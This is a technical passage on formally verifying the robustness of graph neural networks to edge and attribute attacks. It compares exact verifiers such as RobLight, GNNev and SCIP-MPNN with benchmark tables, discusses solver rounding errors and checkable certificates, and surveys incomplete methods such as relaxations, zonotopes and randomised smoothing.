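| Without stored values | 0.007 | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| Without early multiplication | 0.021 | n/a | 0.011 |
| Without budget-based bounds | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Without the rule for picking edges | 0.048 | 0.622 | 0.042 |
| Without any of these | 5.143 | 6.771 | 6.183 |

The rule for picking edges has the largest single effect. Budget-based bounds more than halved SCIP's average time in tests by Hojny and colleagues, but they make no visible difference in RobLight. They take extra time to compute, and Lu and colleagues found that they hardly reduced the number of subproblems. This may be because RobLight's ordinary bounds already improve with every edge it decides.

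With sum aggregation on Cora, the average search corresponds to about 500 subproblems for 30 fragile edges, which allow 53 million graphs at a budget of 10.

### A fourth layer

Lu and colleagues then compared RobLight with GNNev on four-layer networks, using the strong objective and deletions only. They tested every node at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and gave each task one thread, 300 seconds and 8 GB of memory. The table shows three of the five datasets:

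| Dataset and aggregation | Tasks | RobLight solved | Average seconds | GNNev solved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 10,832 | 10,826 | 0.22 | 8,122 | 23.3 |
| Cora, max | 10,832 | 10,813 | 0.36 | 7,092 | 93.6 |
| Cora, mean | 10,832 | 10,832 | 0.11 | 7,473 | 24.0 |
| CiteSeer, sum | 13,248 | 13,228 | 0.13 | 12,367 | 15.2 |
| CiteSeer, max | 13,248 | 13,206 | 0.26 | 11,020 | 71.4 |
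| CiteSeer, mean | 13,248 | 13,234 | 0.09 | 11,708 | 13.9 |
| Wisconsin, sum | 1,004 | 1,001 | 0.30 | 853 | 22.1 |
| Wisconsin, max | 1,004 | 993 | 1.69 | 621 | 77.9 |
| Wisconsin, mean | 1,004 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 741 | 21.0 |

In these tests, GNNev's average time was about 46 to 275 times as long as RobLight's, and RobLight solved nearly all the tasks. The real gap is probably larger, because each average covers only the tasks that the tool completed, and GNNev's averages leave out the tasks that were hardest for it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their own paper that RobLight outperforms GNNev.

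Leaving out failures also distorts the comparison between robust and non-robust tasks. On Cora with sum aggregation, GNNev completed only 69% of the tasks that RobLight proved robust, compared with 84% of the others. Yet robust tasks look easier when only completed tasks are counted, because they took 18 seconds on average and non-robust ones took about 31.

RobLight's runtime rises steeply with the budget. On Cora with sum aggregation, it averaged about 0.01 seconds at budgets of 1 and 2, 0.02 at 5 and 0.85 at 10. All six unsolved tasks had a budget of 10.

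RobLight can also compute a node's robustness radius in one search. Whenever it finds an attack, it lowers the budget and looks for a smaller one. With a limit of 600 seconds per node, it produced these results for the four-layer sum network on Cora:

| Fewest deletions that change the class | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 580 |
| 2 | 349 |
| 3 | 172 |
| 4 | 94 |
| 5 or more | 49 |
| No number of deletions is enough | 1,447 |
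| Not settled in time | 17 |

Most nodes that deletions can flip need three or fewer. The largest finite radius across all five datasets and all three kinds of aggregation was 11. GNNev's results on three-layer Cora networks barely changed between budgets of 10 and 50, presumably because attacks there also need few changes. Once the budget exceeds what any attack needs, raising it adds little difficulty.

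### Why GNNev and SCIP-MPNN changed places

Lu and colleagues also ran all three tools on the weak objective with sum aggregation, and the ranking of the two constraint-based tools was the reverse of the one that Liu and colleagues had found. On Cora, SCIP-MPNN solved 8,912 of 10,832 tasks and GNNev only 7,509. SCIP-MPNN also solved more tasks on the other four datasets. The two experiments differed in several ways:

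| | Liu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 4 |
| Solver for SCIP-MPNN | Gurobi, faster of two versions | SCIP |
| Solver for GNNev | Gurobi | Gurobi |
| Objective in this comparison | Weak | Weak |
| Memory | Server with 252 GB | 8 GB per task |
| Time limit | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Average times | Seem to include some time-outs | Completed tasks only |

The objective can't explain the reversal because it was the same in both. The solver can't directly explain it either. Lu and colleagues avoided Gurobi because SCIP-MPNN had given wrong answers with it, but SCIP was slower in the tests by Hojny and colleagues, so the switch should have put SCIP-MPNN at a disadvantage. The treatment of time-outs affects the averages but not the number of tasks solved.

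That leaves depth and memory. On three layers, GNNev had solved all 10,832 of the corresponding Cora tasks, so a fourth layer together with the smaller memory cost it almost a third of them. The pattern of failures points to the size of the encoding rather than the search:

| Budget, Cora | GNNev solved, of 2,708 | SCIP-MPNN solved, of 2,708 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,228 | 2,699 |
| 2 | 1,946 | 2,560 |
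| 5 | 1,656 | 1,937 |
| 10 | 1,679 | 1,716 |

At a budget of 1, the attacker has at most 5,430 options in all of Cora, including changing nothing. A program could try them all within seconds, yet GNNev failed on 480 nodes. The tasks it did complete at this budget took 21 seconds on average, far below the time limit, so the failures look more like running out of memory than time. Lu and colleagues don't report why tasks failed, so this is a guess. Running both tools on Gurobi with the same memory, at three layers and at four, would settle the question.

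### Neighbourhood size and width

In the four-layer tests with sum aggregation and the strong objective, GNNev completed more tasks on graphs with fewer edges per node: 93% on CiteSeer, 92% on Cornell, 89% on Texas, 85% on Wisconsin and 75% on Cora. CiteSeer has by far the longest attribute vectors of the five, so the number of edges seems to matter more than the number of attributes. This is consistent with the fact that a solver can easily simplify the first layer's contributions when the attributes are fixed.

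The number of nodes in the whole graph matters much less, since a verifier discards everything outside the target's neighbourhood. Yelp has 17 times as many nodes as Cora, with about the same number of edges per node. But the samples Liu and colleagues drew from Amazon and Yelp contain no node with more than 200 others within three steps, so their results don't show whether GNNev could handle a well-connected Amazon user.

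Within those samples, GNNev completed every test in which one attribute varied between its smallest and largest values in the data, for all 25 Amazon attributes and all 32 Yelp attributes. Neither enumeration nor RobLight, which handles only edge changes, can run these tests.

Neither team measured the effect of width separately. Liu and colleagues used 32 numbers per hidden vector throughout, and Lu and colleagues used 32 for node classification and 16 for graph classification. Extra width should slow the constraint-based tools more than RobLight, because each additional ReLU may need another binary variable. RobLight branches only on edges, so a wider network mainly makes each subproblem slower to solve, though it may also loosen the bounds.

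Lu and colleagues knew of no tool with published exact results beyond four layers and a width of 32, and nothing larger seems to have appeared in 2026. They say RobLight can go deeper on graph classification, but they give no figures because the other tools timed out on every example. Four layers is enough for many GNNs used in practice, since these are often shallow, but a width of 32 is more restrictive.

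### Fragile edges and whole graphs

Edge additions are harder to verify than deletions because a sparse graph has far more missing edges than existing ones. Liu and colleagues limited the candidate additions by sampling one missing edge into each node for node classification, and three for graph classification. GNNev then solved every task on Cora, Amazon and Yelp. On CiteSeer with max aggregation, it left 2 tasks unsolved at a budget of 1, 78 at 5 and 152 at 10. These tests had fewer fragile edges than the deletion tests, so they don't show that additions are easy. Liu and colleagues report that difficulty grows rapidly with the number of fragile edges, which they consider a practical limitation of their method.

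Lu and colleagues tested attacks on molecule graphs that could add or delete an edge between any two nodes. The networks had four layers plus a final sum over all nodes. Each graph was tested with six combinations of global and local budgets, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), with a time limit of 600 seconds per task. The comparison didn't include GNNev, and SCIP-MPNN supports only the weak objective with sum aggregation.

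| Dataset, aggregation and objective | Tasks | RobLight solved | Proved robust | Average seconds | SCIP-MPNN solved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, sum, weak | 1,128 | 1,128 | 58 | 0.14 | 478 | 129 |
| ENZYMES, sum, weak | 3,600 | 3,385 | 559 | 15.9 | 672 | 114 |
| MUTAG, sum, strong | 1,128 | 1,128 | 58 | 0.14 | n/a | n/a |
| ENZYMES, sum, strong | 3,600 | 3,556 | 160 | 3.7 | n/a | n/a |
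| MUTAG, max, strong | 1,128 | 1,128 | 3 | 0.01 | n/a | n/a |
| ENZYMES, max, strong | 3,600 | 3,586 | 115 | 0.52 | n/a | n/a |
| MUTAG, mean, strong | 1,128 | 1,094 | 224 | 5.0 | n/a | n/a |
| ENZYMES, mean, strong | 3,600 | 3,487 | 280 | 8.6 | n/a | n/a |

RobLight's lead is even clearer here, but in most of the tasks it solved, it found an attack rather than proving robustness. On ENZYMES with sum aggregation and the strong objective, only 160 of the 3,556 solved tasks were robust, and 109 of those had a budget of 1. At a global budget of 5, it proved robustness in five of 1,800 tasks. The high share of attacks also explains why the strong objective was faster than the weak one. With six classes, it is easier to find an attack that changes the prediction to any other class than one that changes it to a particular class.

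Robust cases remain difficult even for a specialised search. With a global budget of 2 and a local budget of 1, RobLight took an average of 55 seconds on the 24 ENZYMES graphs it proved robust. An ENZYMES graph of about average size, with 33 nodes, has 528 pairs of nodes and therefore about 140,000 admissible versions at a global budget of 2. At a millisecond each, running the network on all of them would take a little over two minutes. RobLight's advantage over enumeration therefore appears small in these cases, although the robust graphs may not be of average size.

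### Aggregation

The hardest aggregation function to verify depends on the tool and the task. For GNNev, max was by far the slowest on four-layer networks, taking 94 seconds on Cora compared with 23 for sum and 24 for mean. Max was also the slowest for RobLight on node classification, though by a smaller margin, because RobLight can't multiply by the weights before aggregating when it uses max.

The order changes on molecules, where RobLight is fastest with max aggregation. The max networks were so easy to attack that only three of the 1,128 MUTAG tasks were robust. The mean networks had 224 robust tasks and took much longer. RobLight's worst result on MUTAG came with mean aggregation, a global budget of 5 and a local budget of 1, where it left 33 of the 188 molecules unsolved.

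## When an exact answer can be wrong

The correctness proofs for exact verifiers assume perfect arithmetic and a solver without bugs. Real solvers round numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. A verifier can therefore report an attack that doesn't work or, more seriously, call a node robust when an attack exists.

### How an absent edge can leak

Gurobi and SCIP calculate in floating-point arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits. Because of rounding, a solution rarely satisfies every constraint to the last digit, so the solvers allow violations up to a tolerance, by default 10^-6. They also accept values for binary variables that are only close to 0 or 1. In a big-M constraint, the large constant M multiplies this error.

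Suppose an absent edge comes from a neighbour with the value h = 5,000, and the bounds on h are L = 0 and U = 10,000. The edge variable e should be 0, but the solver sets it to 0.000001:

| Inequality | e = 0 | e = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| z ≥ L·e | z ≥ 0 | z ≥ 0 |
| z ≤ U·e | z ≤ 0 | z ≤ 0.01 |
| z ≤ h − L·(1 − e) | z ≤ 5,000 | z ≤ 5,000 |
| z ≥ h − U·(1 − e) | z ≥ −5,000 | z ≥ −4,999.99 |

The absent neighbour can now contribute up to 0.01. If the true worst-case margin is 0.004 and the contribution counts fully against the predicted class, the solver can lower the margin to −0.006 and report an attack. The budget doesn't prevent this, since thirty such contributions use only 0.00003 of one edge change. Gurobi's default tolerance for whole-number variables is ten times looser, which would allow a contribution of 0.1.

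A constant of 10,000 is realistic for some networks. In the Amazon model with sum aggregation, the widest second-layer interval that Liu and colleagues report is 14,692, even after tightening and with only one deletion allowed. On Cora the widest is 38, so the leak would be around 0.00004. Tightening the intervals makes answers more reliable as well as faster. On Yelp, it shrinks the widest second-layer interval for sum aggregation from 17,146 to 388, and the possible leak shrinks roughly in proportion.

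### False proofs and the deployed network

Tolerances loosen the constraints, so they mostly create false attacks. False proofs tend to arise elsewhere in the search. If the true lower bound on a subproblem's margin is −10^-9 and rounding turns it into +10^-9, the solver may discard a real attack along with the subproblem. A cut with a slightly wrong coefficient can also discard a real attack. RobLight needs no big-M constants, but its floating-point bounds can also have the wrong sign.

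Even a correct proof about the encoded network may not hold for the deployed one. Machine learning libraries usually run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have only about seven significant digits. Near 10,000, consecutive values are about 0.001 apart. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Worked from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add up a node's neighbours in a different order from one run to the next, so the same graph can produce slightly different scores.

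A verifier can allow for rounding error by requiring the margin to stay above a small threshold that exceeds the largest possible error. Cases with a margin between zero and the threshold then remain undecided, so the method is no longer complete.

### When SCIP and Gurobi disagreed

Hojny and colleagues ran into these problems when they gave the same verification instances to SCIP 8.0.4 and Gurobi 10.0.3. Gurobi reported several instances as infeasible although SCIP had found solutions. Gurobi's developers fixed the bug in a minor release after the team reported it, but the team had no time to repeat all their experiments before publication. They instead added 10^-11, a hundred thousand times less than the usual tolerance, to the right-hand side of one ReLU inequality. This stopped the false infeasibility reports, but Gurobi then frequently returned solutions that violated some constraint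 by more than 10^-6.

They left out every instance with inconsistent results. Subtracting the published counts from the total number of instances shows how many they excluded at each local attack strength s:

| Dataset and attack strength | Instances | Excluded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES, s = 2 | 6,000 | 85 | 1.4% |
| ENZYMES, s = 3 | 6,000 | 145 | 2.4% |
| ENZYMES, s = 4 | 6,000 | 99 | 1.7% |
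| MUTAG, s = 2 | 1,880 | 291 | 15.5% |
| MUTAG, s = 3 | 1,880 | 40 | 2.1% |
| MUTAG, s = 4 | 1,880 | 36 | 1.9% |

The paper doesn't break these counts down by cause. Since the workaround had removed the false "infeasible" reports, most of the exclusions presumably come from solutions that broke the constraints. On ENZYMES at s = 2, there were no exclusions with a global budget of 1% of the edges, but 17 of 600 with a budget of 8%.

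The false "infeasible" reports were easy to recognise here because the solver was minimising the margin, and the original graph is always a solution to that problem. In GNNev's encoding, the same bug would look like a proof of robustness.

Agreement between the solvers isn't conclusive either. Gurobi read its models from files that the SCIP implementation had written, so both solvers would have shared any mistake in the encoding. Hojny and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm an instance is robust without enumerating every graph or relying on a solver's tolerances. They count an instance as robust if every method that finishes in time finds it robust. For the smallest budgets, enumeration would have been a quick independent check. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 pairs of atoms, so an attacker allowed one change has only 154 options, including changing nothing.

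Later researchers handled the problem differently. Lu and colleagues declined to run SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi because the combination could report feasible instances as infeasible. They attribute the bug to SCIP-MPNN's implementation, whereas Hojny and colleagues attribute it to Gurobi. Lu and colleagues' experiments still used Gurobi, because GNNev runs on it. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, compared GNNev with the two versions of SCIP-MPNN that use Gurobi, which they chose for their speed. They ran GNNev with Gurobi 11.0.3 but don't say which Gurobi release they used for SCIP-MPNN, so it is unclear whether the bug could have affected the comparison.

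The published totals show no sign of such errors. On Cora, both tools found 2,544, 2,404 and 2,259 robust nodes at budgets of 1, 2 and 5, respectively. Equal totals don't prove that the tools agreed on every node, and they wouldn't reveal an error common to both. Still, frequent errors in just one tool would probably have produced different totals.

### Checking an attack and checking a proof

A verifier can expose a false attack by rounding each edge variable to 0 or 1 and running the deployed network on the resulting graph. In the leak example, the edge variable rounds to 0 and the network's margin is 0.004, so the attack fails. The verifier then has neither an attack nor a proof, and has to either solve the problem again with stricter tolerances or exclude that graph and continue the search.

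A claim of robustness covers every admissible graph, so no single run can confirm it. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) says that the best many users of mixed-integer solvers could do was to solve the problem with several solvers and compare the results. Proving the solver's code correct would be more convincing, but these programs easily run to several hundred thousand lines. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) argues that it is more realistic to have the solver output, with each answer, a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

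### What a certificate contains

The format that Cheung and colleagues designed, called VIPR, is a list of statements. Each one follows from earlier statements by a simple rule:

- **Linear combination:** multiply earlier inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up.
- **Rounding:** if p_1 + p_2 ≥ 1.5 and both variables are whole numbers, then p_1 + p_2 ≥ 2.
- **Assumption:** introduce a case, such as p ≤ 0.
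- **Unsplitting:** if both p ≤ 0 and p ≥ 1 lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion holds without either assumption.

An invented network shows how this works. The target has one neighbour with the value 4, and the attacker may delete the edge, so the message is 4 − 4p. The first layer computes a = ReLU(2 − 4p) and b = ReLU(4p − 2), and an attack succeeds if a + b ≤ 1. In fact a + b is 2 whether the edge stays or not, but a relaxation that allows p = ½ makes both values 0. The solver must therefore branch on p, and the certificate has to cover both branches:

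| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≥ 2 − 4p and a ≥ 0 | Given (ReLU) |
| 2 | b ≥ 4p − 2 and b ≥ 0 | Given (ReLU) |
| 3 | a + b ≤ 1 | Given (the attack succeeds) |
| 4 | p ≤ 0 | Assumption |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 1 | Steps 1, 2 and 4 give a + b ≥ 2, which contradicts step 3 |
| 6 | p ≥ 1 | Assumption |
| 7 | 0 ≥ 1 | Steps 1, 2 and 6 give a + b ≥ 2, which contradicts step 3 |
| 8 | 0 ≥ 1 | Unsplit steps 5 and 7, since p is a whole number |

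The last line is impossible and no longer depends on an assumption, so no attack exists. The checker needs only exact arithmetic with fractions and uses no information about how the solver found the proof. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) formally defines when such a certificate is valid.

Cheung and colleagues tested the format with an exact version of SCIP on 107 problems from standard collections. On 39 easier problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates, the average time rose from 23 to 48 seconds. Most of the slowdown came from using bounding methods that support certificates, while writing the files took about 7% of the solving time. Checking took 12 seconds on average. Removing unnecessary steps and compressing the files reduced the average certificate size from 77 MB to 10 MB, but on 17 of the 107 problems the file reached the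 10 GB limit.

### Solving with exact fractions

A certificate is only valid if its numbers are exact, which ordinary solvers can't ensure. Since version 10.0, SCIP has had an exact mode, which Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) describe in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. This mode stores every coefficient as a fraction and uses no tolerances. To save time, it still does much of the work in floating-point arithmetic but rounds each result in the safe direction, and it solves linear programs exactly where needed. It can write a VIPR certificate, which a formally verified program can check. The certificate doesn't cover the initial simplification of the problem, although a separate method can certify that step for problems with only binary variables and whole-number data.

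On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances and the default mode solved 342. The exact mode was on average about 11 times slower on instances that at least one version solved, and about 7 times slower on those that every version solved. Part of the gap comes from features the exact mode lacks, since the default mode solved only 235 instances when restricted to the features that the exact mode supports.

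No GNN verifier seems to have used exact solving or published a checked certificate. Liu and colleagues say that mixed-integer methods permit certificates and RobLight doesn't. GNNev still has this advantage only in theory, because it uses Gurobi, a floating-point solver. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* explains that such solvers can't produce independently verifiable certificates.

Most of the encoding would work in the exact mode. Every floating-point weight is already a fraction (the 32-bit version of 0.1, for example, is exactly 13,421,773/134,217,728). The exact mode requires linear constraints, and sum aggregation needs no other kind. Mean aggregation would need its fully linear form instead of GNNev's product of degree and mean. The verifier would also have to round its bounds outward during propagation, because a value of U that is too small by even 10^-12 could exclude a real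 attack. SCIP-MPNN's aggressive tightening would need additional work, since the exact mode runs only extensions that their developers have marked as safe.

If the slowdown for GNNs were tenfold, SCIP's average time with static bounds would rise from 0.17 to about 2 seconds on the two-layer Cora network, which is acceptable. On ENZYMES at s = 2, it would rise from 231 seconds to almost 40 minutes. These are rough guesses, because the tenfold figure comes from general optimisation problems and varies greatly between them.

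Proof production is more advanced for ordinary neural networks. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues extended Marabou so that it can produce a proof of an "unsat" answer. At each leaf of the search tree, the proof gives a weighted sum of constraints that yields a contradiction, much like steps 5 and 7 above. Marabou works with fixed connections, so such proofs could cover attribute changes in a GNN but not edge changes.

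### What a correct proof leaves out

A certificate shows that the constraints have no solution, but not that they describe the right network. If an edge constraint has a reversed sign, the solver could produce a valid certificate for a vulnerable node. A simple test catches many such mistakes. The verifier removes the objective, fixes the edges and attributes to those of a known admissible graph, and checks that the constraints have a solution with the same class scores as the real network.

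The proof also covers only the chosen budgets and fragile edges, so Liu and colleagues call GNNev a "conditional exact verifier" for edge changes. The average Amazon user has about 11,900 missing incoming edges, but the researchers made only one of them fragile in their tests with added edges.

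## What incomplete methods gain and give up

An incomplete verifier usually stops after computing one lower bound on the worst-case margin, and returns "unknown" if that bound isn't positive. In exchange, these methods can handle networks and attacks that exact tools can't. The drawback of randomised smoothing and voting is instead that they certify a classifier other than the one the developer trained.

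### Convex relaxation and duality

Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann published an early certificate for graph convolutional networks (GCNs) in 2019. Their attacker flips binary attributes, such as whether a paper contains a certain word, within a global budget and a budget for each node, but cannot change edges. Finding the worst flips exactly would require restricting attributes to whole numbers and splitting every undecided ReLU into cases. Their method instead allows fractional attributes and replaces each of these ReLUs with a convex region that contains its curve.

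Suppose a ReLU's input y lies in [−1, 2]. The relaxed region is the triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h ≤ ⅔(y + 1). At y = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to ⅔.

In a hypothetical network, two ReLUs receive the same input y and produce outputs h_1 and h_2, and the margin is h_1 − h_2 + 0.5. The two outputs are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.5. The relaxation treats the outputs separately, so at y = 0 it allows h_1 = 0 and h_2 = 0.67, which gives a margin of −0.17. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" even though the prediction is robust.

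Solving a linear program for every node and rival class takes time, and duality offers a shortcut. For any weight λ between 0 and 1, the constraints h_1 ≥ 0 and h_1 ≥ y together imply h_1 ≥ λy. Therefore

h_1 − h_2 ≥ λy − ⅔(y + 1)

The smallest value of the right-hand side over [−1, 2] is a valid lower bound whatever λ is:

| Bound | Lowest h_1 − h_2 | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| True network | 0 | 0.5 |
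| λ = ⅔ | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| λ = 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| λ = 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Plain intervals | −2 | −1.5 |

At λ = ⅔ the variable y cancels, and the bound matches the linear program's. An algorithm can search for good weights and stop at any time, because even poor weights never produce a false certificate.

The loss can grow with depth. In the example, the relaxation puts h_1 − h_2 between −0.67 and 0.67, although it is always 0. If the next layer multiplies this difference by 3, or adds up three neighbours with the same error, the relaxation allows its ReLUs to have inputs anywhere in [−2, 2]. The difference between two equal ReLUs with that input range is then bounded only by [−1, 1], and another such layer widens this to [−1.5, 1.5], so the error grows by half with each layer. With a factor below 2 the error would shrink, so its growth depends on the weights and the number of neighbours as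 well as on depth.

Certificates for edge changes followed. Bojchevski and Günnemann covered networks based on personalised PageRank in 2019, Zügner and Günnemann extended their own work to edges in 2020, and Hongwei Jin and colleagues treated graph classification the same year. In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) point out that the methods of Bojchevski and Günnemann and of Jin and colleagues use a simpler normalisation than the standard GCN, dividing by one node's degree instead of the square root of the product of two nodes' degrees. Without a bound on the difference, their certificates prove nothing about the standard GCN.

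### Polyhedra for attribute changes

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) addresses the same attack as the 2019 method, with binary attributes and fixed edges. It bounds every hidden value between two linear functions of the input attributes. For a ReLU whose sign is undecided, the upper bound is the top edge of the triangle. The lower bound is either h ≥ y or h ≥ 0, whichever leaves the smaller area. On [−1, 2] this is h ≥ y, which leaves an area of 1.5 instead of 3. This choice corresponds to λ = 1 in the table, so it is looser than the best dual bound in that example, but it needs no search.

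The margin then has a lower bound that is linear in the attributes, so the worst flips are easy to find. The method calculates how much each flip would lower the bound, keeps the most damaging flips at each node up to the local budget, and then picks the most damaging of those up to the global budget.

In a two-node example by Chen and colleagues, the margin is half the sum of one attribute's values at the two nodes. Both values are 1, so the margin is 1, and a single flip can only lower it to 0.5. Interval propagation bounds the two class scores separately, at 1.5 or more for the predicted class and 2 or less for its rival. These ranges overlap, so it can't certify the node.

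The selected flips are also a candidate attack. Running the network on them either confirms that the node is vulnerable or leaves it undecided. The table shows the share of nodes certified on PubMed, a citation network of about 19,000 papers, where the attacker could flip at most 1% of each node's attributes:

| Method | Budget 1 | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 73.7% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
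| Dual (2019) | 85.0% | 12.9% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Polyhedra | 85.3% | 13.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |

The polyhedra improve on the dual method mostly in speed and hardly at all in precision. The dual method was more than six times slower on PubMed than on the smallest dataset, while the polyhedra were about three times slower. The two methods certify slightly different sets of nodes, so running both certifies more nodes than running either alone.

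Many of the remaining nodes have known attacks, so these low percentages don't mean the bounds are poor. On average over budgets from 1 to 50, the polyhedra left about 12% of nodes undecided on PubMed and about 4% and 9% on two smaller citation networks.

Such bounds also take little compute and are differentiable, so a developer can train a network to improve them. With standard training, Chen and colleagues could certify 23% of PubMed nodes at a budget of 12. Training with their bound raised this to 80%, while accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. Some of that increase may come from the network becoming easier to bound rather than more robust, and exact verification could distinguish the two.

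Single-node certificates can also be combined into a collective certificate, which assumes that the attacker must use one set of changes against all nodes at once. The collective guarantee can be stronger because changes that damage one node often have no effect on a node far away. On one citation network, no single-node certificate held beyond a budget of 150, but the collective certificate still guaranteed that some predictions would not change at a budget of 1,000.

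### Polynomial zonotopes for edges and attributes together

Ladner and colleagues let edges and attributes vary at the same time and carry the whole set of possible values through the network. They describe each value as a polynomial in shared factors, each between −1 and 1. Suppose a neighbour's value h lies in [−1, 3] and its edge e may be absent:

- h = 1 + 2α_1
- e = ½ + ½α_2
- e·h = ½ + α_1 + ½α_2 + α_1·α_2

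The product is 0 when α_2 = −1 and h when α_2 = 1. Every later value that depends on this edge contains the same α_2, so the method doesn't treat the edge as present in one place and absent in another. The resulting set is called a polynomial zonotope.

The relaxation lets α_2 take any value between −1 and 1, so an edge may be partly present. It also approximates activation functions and the GCN's inverse square root by polynomials, with an error term that covers the difference. The method can handle any activation function that acts on one entry at a time, such as tanh, a smooth function that a MILP cannot encode exactly.

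The running time grows polynomially with the number of uncertain edges but exponentially with depth. In a three-layer network, the number of terms can grow with the ninth power of the number of uncertain edges. The method can merge terms to limit this growth, but the resulting set is looser.

Ladner and colleagues tested three-layer GCNs on protign graphs, with tanh and 64 numbers per node, twice the width used in the exact experiments. Every normalised attribute could vary by 0.001, and up to 5% of the edges were uncertain. With nine uncertain edges, the method took 96% less time than verifying each of the 512 possible graphs separately. If the attributes had been fixed, running the network on all 512 graphs would have taken about half a second, at a millisecond each, so on these small graphs the benefit comes from handling attribute and edge changes together.

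The attacker is also weaker in one respect than in most exact experiments. The fixed edges always include a spanning tree (a set of edges that keeps the graph connected), so no attack can isolate a node. However, the attacker has no budget limit and can remove any combination of the uncertain edges.

Ladner and colleagues trained ten networks of different depths on ENZYMES and tried to verify 50 graphs with each. The last column gives the size of the output set relative to one that ignores the error from the inverse square root:

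| Layers | Graphs verified | Average seconds | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 3 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 90% | 53 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 74% | 185 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 64% | 276 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 54% | 399 | 2.06 |

The decline isn't smooth, since the six-layer network reached 82%. The deeper networks may also be less robust, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline is due to looser bounds. Still, the incomplete method verified half the graphs at ten layers, while the exact results stop at four.

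### Star sets for power grids

Power grid operators can use a GNN as a fast substitute for a numerical simulation, with measurements as node attributes and line properties, such as impedance, as edge attributes. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that now covers such networks. The property to verify is that the output stays within a safe range, instead of that the predicted class stays the same. For example, the predicted voltage at a node has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value.

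NNV uses star sets, which describe the possible values as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, where the weights satisfy linear constraints. According to *Graph Neural Network Reachability*, the linear steps are exact and only the ReLUs lose precision. For each undecided ReLU, NNV solves two linear programs to get tight bounds on its input, then adds the constraints of the triangle relaxation. Node and edge attributes can vary but the edges themselves can't, so a proof doesn't cover the complete failure of a line, which would remove an edge.

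Verifying a three-layer network on a standard 118-node test grid took less than 90 seconds when attributes varied by up to 0.01. A typical node's neighbourhood contained 15 to 35 nodes. Tumlin and colleagues also tested three GNN designs on a 24-node grid, with ten graphs each, and call this a feasibility demonstration. They report violations and unknown cases together, so readers can't tell how often the relaxation failed.

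For ordinary neural networks, the same tool has an exact mode as well as an approximate one, which allows a rare direct comparison. The first two rows concern aircraft collision avoidance and the third concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each instance had a limit of 900 seconds:

| Benchmark | Mode | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, property 3 (20 instances) | Exact | 8 | 3 | 9 | 58 |
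| | Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft, property 4 (20 instances) | Exact | 9 | 3 | 8 | 84 |
| | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Controllers (50 instances) | Exact | 32 | 15 | 3 | 5.4 |
| | Approximate | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0.1 |

The exact mode's averages evidently exclude its time-outs. On property 3, the approximate mode proved two more instances than the exact mode, which ran out of time on nine. So an incomplete method can settle more cases than an exact one when there is a time limit.

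### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing builds a new classifier from the trained network. This classifier makes many randomly altered copies of the input graph, for example by deleting nodes and edges, then runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. An attacker's change can only affect the answers for copies where it survives.

Suppose the noise deletes each node with probability 0.9, and 80% of the noisy copies give "fraud" and 15% "honest". If an attacker adds one fake account, that account survives in 10% of the copies. At worst, "fraud" falls to 70% and "honest" rises to 25%, so the answer is still "fraud". With three fake accounts, at least one survives in 27% of the copies, and "fraud" still leads, at worst by 53% to 42%.

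This argument doesn't use the network's layers or weights, so it works for any architecture and depth. But the method has to estimate the true percentages by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability.

In 2024, Yuni Lai and colleagues published a smoothing method of this kind for attacks that inject new nodes. Li and Wang tested it in *AGNNCert* (2025) with 50,000 random copies, allowing each node's certificate up to a 1% chance of being wrong. Certification took 28 minutes on a version of Cora and almost 17 hours on PubMed, while the plain network needed only a few hundredths of a second. Li and Wang were comparing it with their own method, but using so many copies makes a long running time unavoidable.

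The sampling mode in NNV3 gives a weaker guarantee. It draws inputs at random and computes a set that, with 99.9% confidence, contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of inputs from the same distribution. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so the guarantee is more useful against measurement noise than against attacks. Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated this mode on an object detector, not a GNN.

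### Splitting the graph and voting

AGNNCert avoids the uncertainty of sampling. It assigns each edge to one of T subgraphs with a hash function, which always puts the same edge in the same subgraph. The network classifies the target in every subgraph, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote.

If c_a is the number of votes for the winner and c_b the number for the runner-up, the prediction survives

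M = ⌊(c_a − c_b − t) / 2⌋

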